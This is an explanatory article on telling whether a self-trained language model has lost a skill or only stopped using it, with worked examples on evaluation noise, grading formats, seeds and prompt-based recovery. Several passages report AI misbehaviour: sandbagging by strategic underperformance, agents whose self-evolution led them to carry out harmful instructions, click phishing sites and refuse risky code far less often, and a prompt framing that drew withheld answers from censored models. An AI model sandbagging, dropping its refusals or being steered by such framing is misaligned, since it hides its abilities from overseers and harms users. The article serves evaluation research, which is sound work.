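# Testing whether a self-trained model has lost a skill or stopped using it

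## Self-training loops and two explanations of a falling score

A self-training loop trains a language model on its own outputs over repeated rounds, using some kind of score to select which outputs it learns from. Developers run these loops because expert-written training examples are slow and expensive to collect, and because human marks are less informative once a model performs about as well as the people marking it. The loops often raise the scores they target, but they can lower others. After training, a model that used to show its working, answer well in Portuguese or refuse dangerous requests may do so rarely or never.

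A fall of this kind has two obvious explanations. Training may have destroyed the skill, or the model may still have it but no longer use it by default. The score looks the same either way, so testers try to bring the skill back by changing the prompt, adding worked examples, taking many samples or doing a little extra training. They then infer the explanation from which of these methods work.

### How a loop works

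A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. To find out what a self-training loop did, a tester needs the pre-loop checkpoint, saved before the loop began, and the post-loop checkpoint, saved after it ran.

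In each round of a self-training loop, the model generates answers to a batch of prompts, a scorer rates them, and the ratings are used either to select good answers or as rewards. An update then changes the weights to make answers like the better ones more probable, and the updated model starts the next round. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such a loop around Meta's open model Llama 2 70B, after some initial training on human-written examples. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times, from 0 to 5, against a written list of criteria. Yuan and colleagues averaged the grades, paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest, discarded ties, and trained the model to prefer the better answer. Two rounds of this, on 3,964 and then 6,942 pairs, raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%,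 as judged by GPT-4, but did not improve its mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took this to suggest that the loop mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had. If a loop can bring existing skills into use, it can presumably push others out of use as well.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that a self-training loop run repeatedly and without continuing human annotation, so outside models and programs may do the scoring. Where software can verify an answer, the scorer can be a checker, which compares the final result with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. For essays or medical advice, where no such program exists, developers use a judge, a language model whose scores serve as the training reward. The judge can be a separate model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond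 Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge either labels preferred answers for training a reward model or provides the rewards directly. The model can also judge itself, as Llama did. Developers now combine these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes using rule-based checkers for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained grades answers against rubrics and is also trained to grade.

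The choice of scorer affects what counts as a fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original model.

When the model scores itself, a little mathematics shows how a loop can bury a skill without damaging it. Write p(y) for the probability that the current model gives answer y to some prompt. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, take the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so that an answer scores well if the model already finds it likely. The next model, q, is the one that maximises

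E[log p(y)] − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p),

where the expectation runs over answers drawn from q, the KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets how cheap it is to move. The exact solution makes q(y) proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + β. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, a carefully worked one with probability 40% and a quick one with 60%, and let β be 1. Each round then squares the odds. The careful answer drops to 31%, then 16%, then 4%.

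That calculation does not depend on which answer is right. Fu and colleagues prove that this kind of iteration stabilises the model and that the influence of a poor starting point fades exponentially with the number of rounds, provided the model keeps a minimum confidence in its top answer and a clear margin over the second-ranked one. But they count an update as a failure when the model gives its top answer a probability of one half or less, so the guarantee concerns self-consistency and does not protect a skill that appeared only in the model's second-ranked answers.

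### Training, prompting and sampling

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data pair each prompt with a desired answer, and the update makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the update makes highly rewarded ones more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so. Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, reduce the computing resources either method needs. They leave the original weights frozen and add to each chosen weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, and training adjusts only those thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in full training. Light fine-tuning is further training on few examples or few parameters,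 intended to be too little to teach the skill from nothing. Adapters are one way to limit the number of parameters trained.

Other methods don't change the weights. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the question. Sampling draws each word from probabilities the model produces, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most likely words. The solve rate is the share of sampled answers to one problem that are correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for independent samples with solve rate p. A solve rate of 2% is easy to miss with a single sample, but it gives a pass@100 of about 87%.

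All of these count as elicitation, a general word for attempts to bring out the best performance a model has in it.

### What it means to have a skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives informal definitions that suit this problem well. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not in effect supply the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knew no French could look the words up. A capability is hidden from someone if a prompt exists that brings it out but that person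 does not know the prompt, so a skill can be hidden from an outside auditor even when the developer knows about it.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a more obvious case of a prompt that supplies the answer. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but this doesn't show that it can add. The paper suggests varying the input. If the model is adding, its answer will change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. The same check is useful whenever an elaborate prompt appears to revive a skill.

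It is much easier to show that a model has a skill than to show that it lacks one. A single reasonable prompt that brings out the skill is enough to show the model has it, but even after a hundred prompts fail, another might still work, a difficulty Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition deliberately excludes skills that a user could bring out only by fine-tuning.

A disposition is what a model tends to do by default, given what it is able to do. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) builds its test suite around this difference. It measures what a model can do under ideal prompting (CAN), what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and at what length (WILL), and how reliably it follows instructions and formats (HOW). Averaging the scores hides much of this detail. When the team fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its score on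 a standard knowledge test rose by 0.4% and its instruction-following by 0.7%, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not a self-training loop, but there is no obvious reason a loop would do less damage.

A change in disposition can lower a model's score even when its ability is unchanged. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success as rising steadily with capability. For a tendency, the chance is highest within a band and falls when the tendency is too weak or too strong. In the paper's example, a system that prefers red must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference is enough to produce the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the same preference does no harm. Someone who saw only the first case might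 conclude that the system could not compare numbers.

The extreme form of a dispositional failure is sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a task it could do better. Greenblatt and colleagues imitated deliberately hidden skills by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

### Loss of access

The contrast between "cannot" and "does not by default" omits a case usually called loss of access. A skill may still be stored in the weights even though ordinary prompts no longer elicit it, and this can happen without any change in the model's goal.

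In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented biographies until it could recall every fact about two sets of people, A and B. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with those in set B. Recall of the A facts collapsed early on, then partly came back as training continued on the new people alone, and only later declined slowly and permanently. The new data contained no A facts and could not have retaught them, so they must have survived the collapse.

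Early in fine-tuning, the updates pushed the internal representations of all the old facts in one common direction, towards the kind of answer that the new data rewarded. The facts stayed distinct, but the output layer could no longer map them to the A answers. In a stripped-down version of the model, at the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer for most A facts still ranked first among the answers typical of A, but the answers favoured by the new data scored higher. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the trained network, the collapse disappeared. The later erosion came from the accumulation of small changes specific to each fact. Loss of access and real loss can therefore occur in the same model, in proportions that change during training, and accuracy measured at a single checkpoint cannot separate them.

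These experiments show that the third possibility is real, but they concern recall of facts, mostly in small models, and a skill such as proof-writing may behave differently. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies private information that fine-tuning makes retrievable again, rightly uses "hidden" to describe only behaviour, since poor direct recall implies neither that the information is gone nor that it is intact.

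### The inference from recovery

With these terms in place, the reasoning that testers rely on can be set out in four lines.

1. The behaviour disappeared during the loop.
2. A small intervention that could not have taught the skill restores it.
3. So the skill was there all along.
4. So what changed was the model's disposition.

An early version appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Before each test problem, the prompt showed Codex three solved problems with either correct or subtly buggy solutions. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy ones, the gap grew with model size, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex could write better code after correct examples, and a little fine-tuning could presumably teach it to recognise the instruction, so the paper concluded that Codex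 was misaligned with its users' intentions. The main rival explanation was that the buggy examples might have confused Codex, leaving it unable to write good code in that setting rather than misaligned. The paper considered this unlikely to matter much because Codex was trained on public code, which contains many such bugs.

The first line of the argument depends on careful measurement, and it sometimes fails. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes losses after training that looked like forgetting until the right control showed otherwise. The second line and the last step have deeper weaknesses.

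The second line depends on the words "could not have taught". The Codex paper counts a model as capable of a task if fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used brings out the performance, provided that the fine-tuning draws on latent ability and does not add any. A dataset a thousand times smaller than a pre-training corpus could still hold a full course in most subjects, so the test depends on the proviso about latent ability, which is the point in dispute. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024) notes that fine-tuning on a small dataset generally beats training from scratch on the same data, because the model already brings so much with it. For the same reason, a few examples can bring back an unused skill, but they might also teach a related skill the model never had. Harding and Sharadin also identify a model by its architecture and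 weights. By that convention a fine-tuned checkpoint is strictly a different model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the one that failed. The training set, like the French dictionary, may have supplied the missing skill.

The last step, from "the skill was there" to "the disposition changed", fails if the score fell because the model lost access to the skill. The biography experiment satisfies the first three lines about as well as any experiment could. Recall disappeared, training that contained none of the A facts partly restored it, and the facts had been there throughout. One could call the model's tendency to give the new answers a disposition in a very thin sense, but it would be odd to say that the model had stopped wanting to recall set A. Even a real change in default behaviour need not be a change of goals.

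The two diagnoses call for different responses. A model that has lost the skill needs repair, and the methods for this are fairly well understood. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in text resembling the original pre-training data greatly reduces forgetting during fine-tuning, and that the model can generate this text itself, though most of the experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters. If the model's aims have shifted, restoring its test score may not reverse the shift. The falling score is then evidence of value drift, a gradual change over training in what the model is disposed to pursue or avoid, and it casts doubt on how the model will behave in untested situations.

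*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. It examines SEAgent, a computer-using agent that trains itself on tasks of growing difficulty. Before self-training, SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites; afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. The paper describes this as lost refusal ability and a "catastrophic forgetting" of risk awareness. Both descriptions imply damage, but the same before-and-after comparison fits an agent that can still recognise a phishing site and now tends to continue with the task anyway. The results are less ambiguous in another experiment, in which a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model summarised strategies from its past work and then received those notes in its prompt. Its refusal rate on requests for risky code fell from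 99.4% to 54.4%. Its weights had not changed, so nothing can have been erased.

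## Confirming that the loop really lowered performance

The claim that a behaviour disappeared during the loop usually rests on two test scores, one for the pre-loop checkpoint and one for the post-loop checkpoint. The second score can be lower even if the model's abilities have not changed, because of evaluation noise, a limit on answer length, a grader that expects a particular format, or a mix-up over which checkpoint came first. A tester who doesn't rule out these causes may spend weeks trying to recover a skill that never went away.

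In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how large such errors can be. They ran three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy, the frozen control. The control is not trained between evaluations, so any change in its results is noise. A loss in the trained model counts only if it clearly exceeds that noise.

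In each round, the model attempted 256 mathematics problems, and the team trained rank-32 adapters on at most one selected solution per problem. One selection method, STaR, kept solutions whose final answer matched the known one. The other, majority voting, sampled eight answers, treated the most common as correct and kept a solution that agreed with it, so the model supplied its own scores. For comparison, the team also trained the model on correct solutions written by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They expected this method, called distillation, to produce real learning.

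### One answer per problem is not enough

A common way to look for losses is to ask each question once before training and once after, at temperature zero. The model then always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so an unchanged model should give the same answer every time. Xu and colleagues ran the frozen control twice this way on 200 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition questions. It appeared to lose 9 problems and gain 6 between the two runs, even though its weights had not changed.

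The cause is mostly how servers handle requests. A server processes many prompts in one batch, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on what else is in the batch. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, which changes the rest of the answer. On one geometry problem, the two outputs were identical for 1,523 characters before they diverged, and one reached the correct answer of 180 degrees while the other reached 120.

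Xu and colleagues tested this explanation. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts flipped between two passes, compared with 4 when requests were sent one at a time. Sending requests singly therefore removes most of the false changes, but enough remain to mislead on a small test.

The flips are also a poor measure of how well the model knows a problem. One number-theory question counted as lost although the model solved it in 89.8% of samples at both evaluations. An algebra question counted as gained even though its solve rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

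### Solve rates and the threshold band

The alternative is to estimate each problem's solve rate from many samples. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem at every checkpoint, at a temperature of 0.8. With k samples, the standard error of a solve rate is at most √(1/4k), which is 4.4 percentage points when k is 128. They used it to set a band around one half:

1/2 ± 2√(1/4k), or roughly 0.41 to 0.59.

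A problem counts as solved at or above the top of the band and as unsolved below the bottom. In between, it keeps its status from the previous checkpoint, so a slip from 0.52 to 0.47 does not count as a loss. The first checkpoint has no predecessor, so its cut-off is one half. A problem that starts at 0.52 can therefore become unsolved by falling only 12 points, which leaves some false losses. With this rule, the frozen control showed one loss and no gains on the 200 problems that had previously produced 15 flips.

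Xu and colleagues summarise the changes in a corruption-to-learning ratio, which is the number of problems solved at the start but not at the end, divided by the number solved at the end but not at the start. A ratio above 1 means the model lost more problems than it gained over the loop. The greedy comparison gave the untrained model a ratio of 9/6, or 1.5. This example shows that a ratio of two small counts is unreliable, so it is safer to report the counts themselves.

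The choice of problems matters as much as the number of samples, because a model can only lose skills it already had. Xu and colleagues predicted that majority voting would do the most damage where the vote was least reliable. On problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the vote was wrong at least 70% of the time, but the model lost nothing. It had solved only 8 of the 60 problems to begin with. MATH-500 has the opposite weakness. The model solves most of it comfortably, so few problems are close enough to the threshold to cross it.

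They therefore built a borderline set. They sampled 8 answers to each of 10,999 problems, kept 1,163 with solve rates near one half, and measured those again with 128 samples to get the baseline. The second measurement is essential because some problems get into the set partly through a lucky or unlucky first result, and their next result will tend to move back towards their true rate. With a fresh baseline, that movement happens before the comparison begins.

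### Losses that exceed the noise

On the borderline set, both self-training methods raised the average while removing many problems the model used to solve.

| Training | Problems gained | Problems lost | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 149 | 106 | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| Majority voting | 145 | 88 | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Distillation | 161 | 177 | 55.0% | 54.6% |
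| None (frozen control, median) | 10 | 8 | – | – |

Comparing two evaluations of the untrained model gave 5 false losses from noise. But the trained models had four checkpoints each, which gave their problems more chances to cross the band, so Xu and colleagues arranged the untrained evaluations in sequences of four as well. This gave the figure of 8 for the frozen control. The self-training losses are still 11 to 13 times that figure.

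Most of the losses are also large. Across 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's solve rate moved by more than 23.4 points. Under STaR, 58 of the 106 losses were larger than that, as were 60 of the 88 under majority voting. The untrained model had solved 711 of the problems, so STaR lost about 15% of them and majority voting about 12%. Those percentages would be lower on an ordinary test, because the team chose problems that the model could easily either solve or fail.

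One of the lost problems asks for 199 in binary and then for the number of ones minus the number of zeros. Before training, the model wrote 11000111, counted five ones and three zeros, and answered 2. It got this right in 104 of 128 samples. After three rounds of majority voting, it wrote the same binary string but counted six ones and answered 3, and only 8 of 128 samples were right. Xu and colleagues comment that nothing has been forgotten and that a single step has become unreliable. The transcripts show that the model can still convert the number to binary, but they don't establish that nothing has been forgotten, because the model might not be able to count the digits correctly even under a different prompt. Another round of majority voting would not correct the mistake, because 3 is now the most common answer and would become the training target.

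Xu and colleagues did not try to recover any of the lost problems by prompting or retraining. They do label some problems "recovered" (25 under STaR and 19 under majority voting), but these are problems that fell below the threshold and came back in a later round of the same loop. The experiment shows that default performance dropped, but not why. The 8 correct samples suggest repeated sampling as an obvious next step, since it can serve as a recovery test.

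The evidence comes from only one model family and about 270 training updates. The borderline problems come from a public training set that was probably in Qwen's pre-training data, so some of the losses may reflect disrupted recall of particular answers rather than weaker reasoning.

### Length limits, answer formats and mislabelled checkpoints

Distillation has the largest losses in the table, but its student had learned from the teacher to explain at length. The evaluation stopped every output at 2,048 tokens, and an output that stopped before stating an answer scored zero. The share of outputs that reached this limit rose from 16.5% before training to 65.3% after the first round. Among the outputs that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, compared with a rise from 65.5% to 70.2% for STaR. Xu and colleagues therefore excluded distillation's losses from their conclusions. For the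 two self-training methods, the share of cut-off outputs stayed between 12% and 17%, so the token limit does not explain their losses.

The accuracy of finished outputs is only suggestive, because hard problems tend to need long answers. When more outputs hit the limit, the ones that finish may be answers to easier problems. An output can also reach the limit and still contain a correct answer. After the first round of distillation, mean accuracy was 61.0% even though 65.3% of outputs ran to the limit, so many of those outputs must have given a correct answer and then kept writing. The better test is to rerun both checkpoints with a much higher limit and see how much of the loss disappears.

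A grader's format requirements can shift a score just as far. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a multilingual model from the Indian company Gnani.AI. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the others. During training, the model's score on the MATH benchmark rose by about 35 points, and the share of outputs with the final answer in a box, the usual format for mathematics benchmarks, rose from 55.2% to 91.6%. Answers without a box had almost never earned credit.

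The two effects can be separated with a little arithmetic. Write b for the share of boxed answers and a for the accuracy among them, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. Leaving aside the small credit for unboxed answers, the change in score is

(b₁ − b₀)·a₀ + b₁·(a₁ − a₀).

The first term, the change in boxing, is 33.1 points. The second, the change in accuracy, is 1.4 points, because accuracy among boxed answers only rose from 91.1% to 92.6%. About 95% of the improvement therefore accompanied a change in presentation. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers by meaning, so nobody knows how many were right. Still, a loop that taught a model to stop boxing its answers could produce a 33-point "loss" in the same way.

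The usual remedy is to regrade with a more tolerant program, but sometimes the loss remains. The same model got much worse at answering questions by quoting from a passage in an Indian language. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the expected answer, fell from 36.5 to 17.2, and a grader that tolerated extra prose barely changed the result. The answers had changed language, with the share written in English rising from 8.7% to 91.7%. This is a real failure for a user who asked in Hindi. But an English answer shares few words with a Hindi one even when it identifies the right part of the passage, so the score does not show that the model stopped finding the answer. Translating the answers before grading them would help determine whether it did.

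A lenient grader can also cause errors. When a program can't find a marked answer, a common fallback is to take the last number in the text. Xu and colleagues rejected this after a pilot run in which the fallback supplied 78% of all extracted answers. If a grader is equally strict at both checkpoints, it lowers both scores, and most of the error cancels out in the difference. But a fallback that is right or wrong more or less at random will switch some problems between correct and incorrect for no reason, and each switch looks like a gain or a loss.

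The baseline can also be wrong. Raj and colleagues at first compared their trained model with a checkpoint from an earlier training pass instead of the one from which reinforcement learning had started. That comparison showed a loss of 0.78 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 10.87 on a cross-language summarisation task. Compared with the correct checkpoint, the model had gained 9.47 and 5.81 points. An apparent gain of 40 points on the 2025 AIME shrank to 1.46. Checking that nearly all the baseline scores matched had not revealed the mistake. The team found it from the file path in the evaluation record.

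### Different seeds, different verdicts

A training run involves random choices, such as the order of examples and which answers the model samples, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Xu and colleagues repeated both self-training methods with two more seeds and compared all the runs on the same 175 borderline problems. STaR's corruption-to-learning ratio was 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45, so it gained more than it lost every time. Majority voting's ratio was 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, and its accuracy rose by 4.0 points in the first run but fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two.

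Resampling the test problems from the first run gave a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for majority voting, but both later results fell outside it. The interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from the first run alone.

To find out whether one trained model got worse, a tester needs to evaluate that model repeatedly, and training more models with different seeds doesn't help. But showing that the training method causes losses takes more than one training run.

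In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning instead of as a filter for training examples. They did three runs on a harder set of training problems, seen in the same order. All three ended with the model repeating itself without stopping, one after one round, another after two and the last after three. In the run that failed after two rounds, the majority vote's accuracy on the training problems had risen from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of test outputs hitting the length limit went from 47% to 96%. Training metrics can therefore improve while the model gets worse, so a separate evaluation is needed.

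Small behavioural probes are the easiest to misread. Using 10 harmful requests, Xu and colleagues found that the model's refusal rate had dropped by 10 points, which fitted earlier reports of safety loss such as the SEAgent case. The drop disappeared when they used 50 requests. They then ran the larger probe three times on the same stored checkpoints, and for majority voting the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second change was statistically significant, so someone who had done only that run could have reported it as a real drop.

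The larger probe collected 200 answers, four to each request. But answers to the same request resemble one another, so the 200 carried about as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones. The probe could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. It could have missed a moderate decline in refusals, and Xu and colleagues do not conclude that the training was safe. Their method also counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared in the first 400 characters, so it would have counted a model that had switched to politely changing the subject as complying.

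### A coding score that rose and collapsed

The largest reported fall is in Lin (2026), *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*. Lin trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, and rewarded a program only if it passed all its tests. In a single run of 200 steps, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The type of problem stayed the same throughout, so the fall was not caused by learning a different task. Lin suggests that training first sharpened abilities the model already had, then narrowed it to a few patterns that had earned reward and overwrote its broader knowledge of programming.

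That may be right, but the measurements leave room for doubt. Each step's score came from 16 programs written for one randomly chosen problem, so 25% and 81% would correspond to 4 and 13 passes. An easy problem followed by a hard one could make the score drop sharply even if the model had not changed. Lin reduces this noise by smoothing the trend over five steps, and a long stretch near zero would be hard to explain by chance. But when Lin restarted training from step 150, by which point the model had supposedly collapsed, its first score was 41%. That was higher than the 31% first score from the step 100 checkpoint, which Lin describes as only degrading.

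Lin also reports no figures for output length, cut-off outputs or format errors. A model that could no longer program would have a pass rate near zero, but so would one that wrote endless comments or wrapped its code in a way the grader could not read. Xu and colleagues saw runaway repetition in their experiments, which makes this kind of output failure a serious possibility.

The evidence for a smaller fall is better. Lin ran chains of ten short training runs, 20 steps each, with five seeds. With REINFORCE, the pass rate within a run peaked at 34.3% on average and ended at 16.6%. With GRPO, it peaked at 36.9% and ended at 20.4%. The drop was about 17 points with either method, and no run lost more than 50 points. The GRPO chains finished higher, at 20.7% compared with 11.8% for REINFORCE, though the intervals for these two scores overlap slightly. GRPO appears to have carried more of each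 run's learning into the next, so the scores settled at a higher level but still fell within runs.

Even the 17-point drop has to be compared with a frozen control. The peak is the best of 20 noisy readings, and the best of 20 will usually beat the last one even if the model never changes. Lin does not report how large this gap would be for a frozen model. The comparison of final scores avoids the problem because it doesn't involve picking a peak.

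The choice of test set also affects whether training appears to have lowered performance. After five REINFORCE runs, the 7B models averaged 12.3% on one held-out Python test, compared with 25.0% for the untrained 7B model and 37.7% for an untrained 32B model. On a second Python test, matched in difficulty to the training problems, the trained models averaged 41.5%, ahead of the 32B model's 34.2%. Lin gives no score for the untrained 7B model on the second test, so we can't tell whether training lowered performance there.

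Lin tried to recover the model by restarting training from step 150, but it ended at 0% after 20 more steps, and Lin concludes that it could not recover. Those steps used the same method that had preceded the fall in performance, so they show only that more of the same training did not repair the model. A different prompt or a few good examples might have.

### A checklist, and how much data is enough

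Before any recovery test, a tester should have the following in place.

- Keep the pre-loop checkpoint, the one after each round and the final one, and record the exact file behind every score. Intermediate checkpoints can change the story. Under majority voting, accuracy on the borderline set peaked at 60.5% after the second round, and the number of lost problems then rose from 59 to 88 in the third.
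- Evaluate an untrained copy as often as the trained model, with the same prompts, server, length limit and grader. If repeated evaluations cost too much, a calculation that treats each sample as an independent coin toss gives a good approximation for solve rates. For the borderline set it predicted about 4 false losses between two evaluations, where Xu and colleagues measured about 3. It does not work for greedy decoding, where it predicts no changes at all.
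- Log output length, the share of outputs that hit the limit, the share with a readable answer and how the grader found it. For a multilingual model, log the answer's language too. If any of these moved during the loop, rerun both checkpoints with a higher limit or a more tolerant grader.
- Some models can answer either directly or after a long passage of reasoning, often called thinking mode. Score the two modes separately, and decide in advance which part of the output counts. Raj and colleagues found that including the reasoning changed one checkpoint's accuracy on boxed answers by nearly five points.
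- Use at least three training seeds for any claim about the method, and test them all on the same problems.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real change of a given size. It depends on the number of problems and the number of samples per problem. To see the effect of the number of samples, Xu and colleagues recounted the losses on the borderline set using fewer than their original 128 samples. The last column shows the false losses between two evaluations of the frozen control.

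| Samples per problem | Threshold band | Lost under STaR | Lost under majority voting | Lost by frozen control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25–0.75 | 64 | 69 | 7 |
| 32 | 0.32–0.68 | 83 | 88 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.38–0.62 | 95 | 79 | 7 |
| 128 | 0.41–0.59 | 106 | 88 | 5 |

Sixteen samples per problem were enough to show that both methods had lowered the model's performance, and that is an eighth as many as 128. Identifying which problems the model stopped solving takes more samples, because a solve rate estimated from 16 can easily be off by 12 points. Even 128 samples can't prove that a skill is gone, because if none of them is correct, the true solve rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

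The number of problems limits what a tester can compare. Only problems near the threshold are likely to cross it, and on the borderline set about one in five did. Xu and colleagues calculated that they would need about 249 crossings for each method to tell whether STaR or majority voting does more damage, assuming the difference seen in a pilot study. The pilot had 112 problems and produced 24 crossings. Verma (2026) similarly reports in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

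For refusals and other behaviours, a tester with a fixed budget should usually add prompts before adding samples per prompt. Precision improves with the square root of the number of prompts, so if 50 prompts are enough to detect a change of 11 points, detecting a change of 5 points would take roughly 240.

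## Recovering the skill without changing the weights

Once noise and grading errors have been ruled out as causes of a drop, the easiest next step is to change the prompt or draw more samples. Neither changes the weights, so a skill that returns this way must have come from the post-loop checkpoint or from the prompt. The tests below run roughly from the least to the most demanding, and most of the care they require is in ruling out the prompt as the source.

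Each test should include the pre-loop checkpoint, because a better prompt often helps both models. Suppose a new prompt raises the post-loop model's score from 40% to 55%, and the pre-loop model scores 60% with the same prompt. The recovery fraction is the post-loop model's gain divided by the gap between its starting score and the pre-loop model's score with the new prompt. Here it is 15/20, or 75%. Using the pre-loop model's score with the old prompt instead, say 50%, would make the recovery look more than complete. Both models should get equally thorough prompt searches. The tester should choose prompts on one set of questions and score them on another, because the best of 50 wordings on any one set wins partly by luck.

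### Restoring the original format

A self-training loop usually uses one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) and one chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's). The model can learn new habits that depend on either one. So the tester runs the post-loop model in the exact format in which the pre-loop model showed the skill, and keeps the questions, grader, temperature and length limit the same.

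*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports one apparent loss that a change of format reversed. The researchers trained several models to reason in Greek, and a deficit of 3.0 points on commonsense questions appeared in all 12 trained versions. When they asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. The models could evidently still tell right answers from wrong ones. It is less certain that they could write those answers unaided, because a constrained format can let a model recognize an answer instead of writing it. If the lost skill involves writing, the tester has to return to open-ended answers before calling it recovered.

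Models trained to withhold information can respond even more strongly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese open models whose training discourages accurate answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked each of 90 questions ten times and checked the answers against more than 1,500 verified facts. A fact counted as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

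| Prompt | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8% | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| System prompt asking for accuracy or honesty | 76.1% | 26.9% | – |
| Plain text without a chat template | 85.1% | 60.9% | 86.7% |
| 16 worked examples on other subjects | 85.9% | 49.7% | 92.0% |

None of these prompts contained the missing facts, so the models must have known them already. However, the plain-text prompt not only dropped the template but also presented the question as part of a transcript in which a censored system has just dodged it and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. The new speaker may have mattered more than the missing template, and finding out would require changing one at a time. There was also no checkpoint from before the censorship training, so nobody can calculate a recovery fraction. The closest substitute for a ceiling is GPT-4.1 mini's 97.8%,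 which is inflated because the facts came from that model's own answers.

### Allowing step-by-step reasoning

Self-training that rewards short answers can teach a model to stop writing out the reasoning that a skill depends on. To check for this, the tester asks the model to reason step by step, or turns on its thinking mode, and raises the length limit so that longer answers can finish. The tester keeps the rest of the prompt the same.

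*Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared pass@k on factual questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset, and nearly doubled it in some cases. The advantage was often larger at high k, so with reasoning off, the models almost never produced some answers even over many samples. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to reason on trivia and search-engine questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and found that their default reasoning did not give their best recall.

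A model that answers correctly after long reasoning may not be using the skill being tested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) considers three explanations for why reasoning improves accuracy. Reasoning may make the answers more varied, so that one of them happens to be right. It may let the model derive the answer from other things it knows, or it may help the model retrieve the fact. The paper favours retrieval because each question concerned a single fact that needed no derivation, and the gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. That argument doesn't apply to mathematics or programming, where derivation is the skill being tested.

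The wording of the prompt also matters. "Think step by step" adds no information about the task, but a more detailed prompt can supply the method. If the model that miscounted the digits of 11000111 after three rounds of majority voting were told to number each digit and keep two running tallies, a correct answer would show only that it can follow a procedure.

### Saying what the grader rewards

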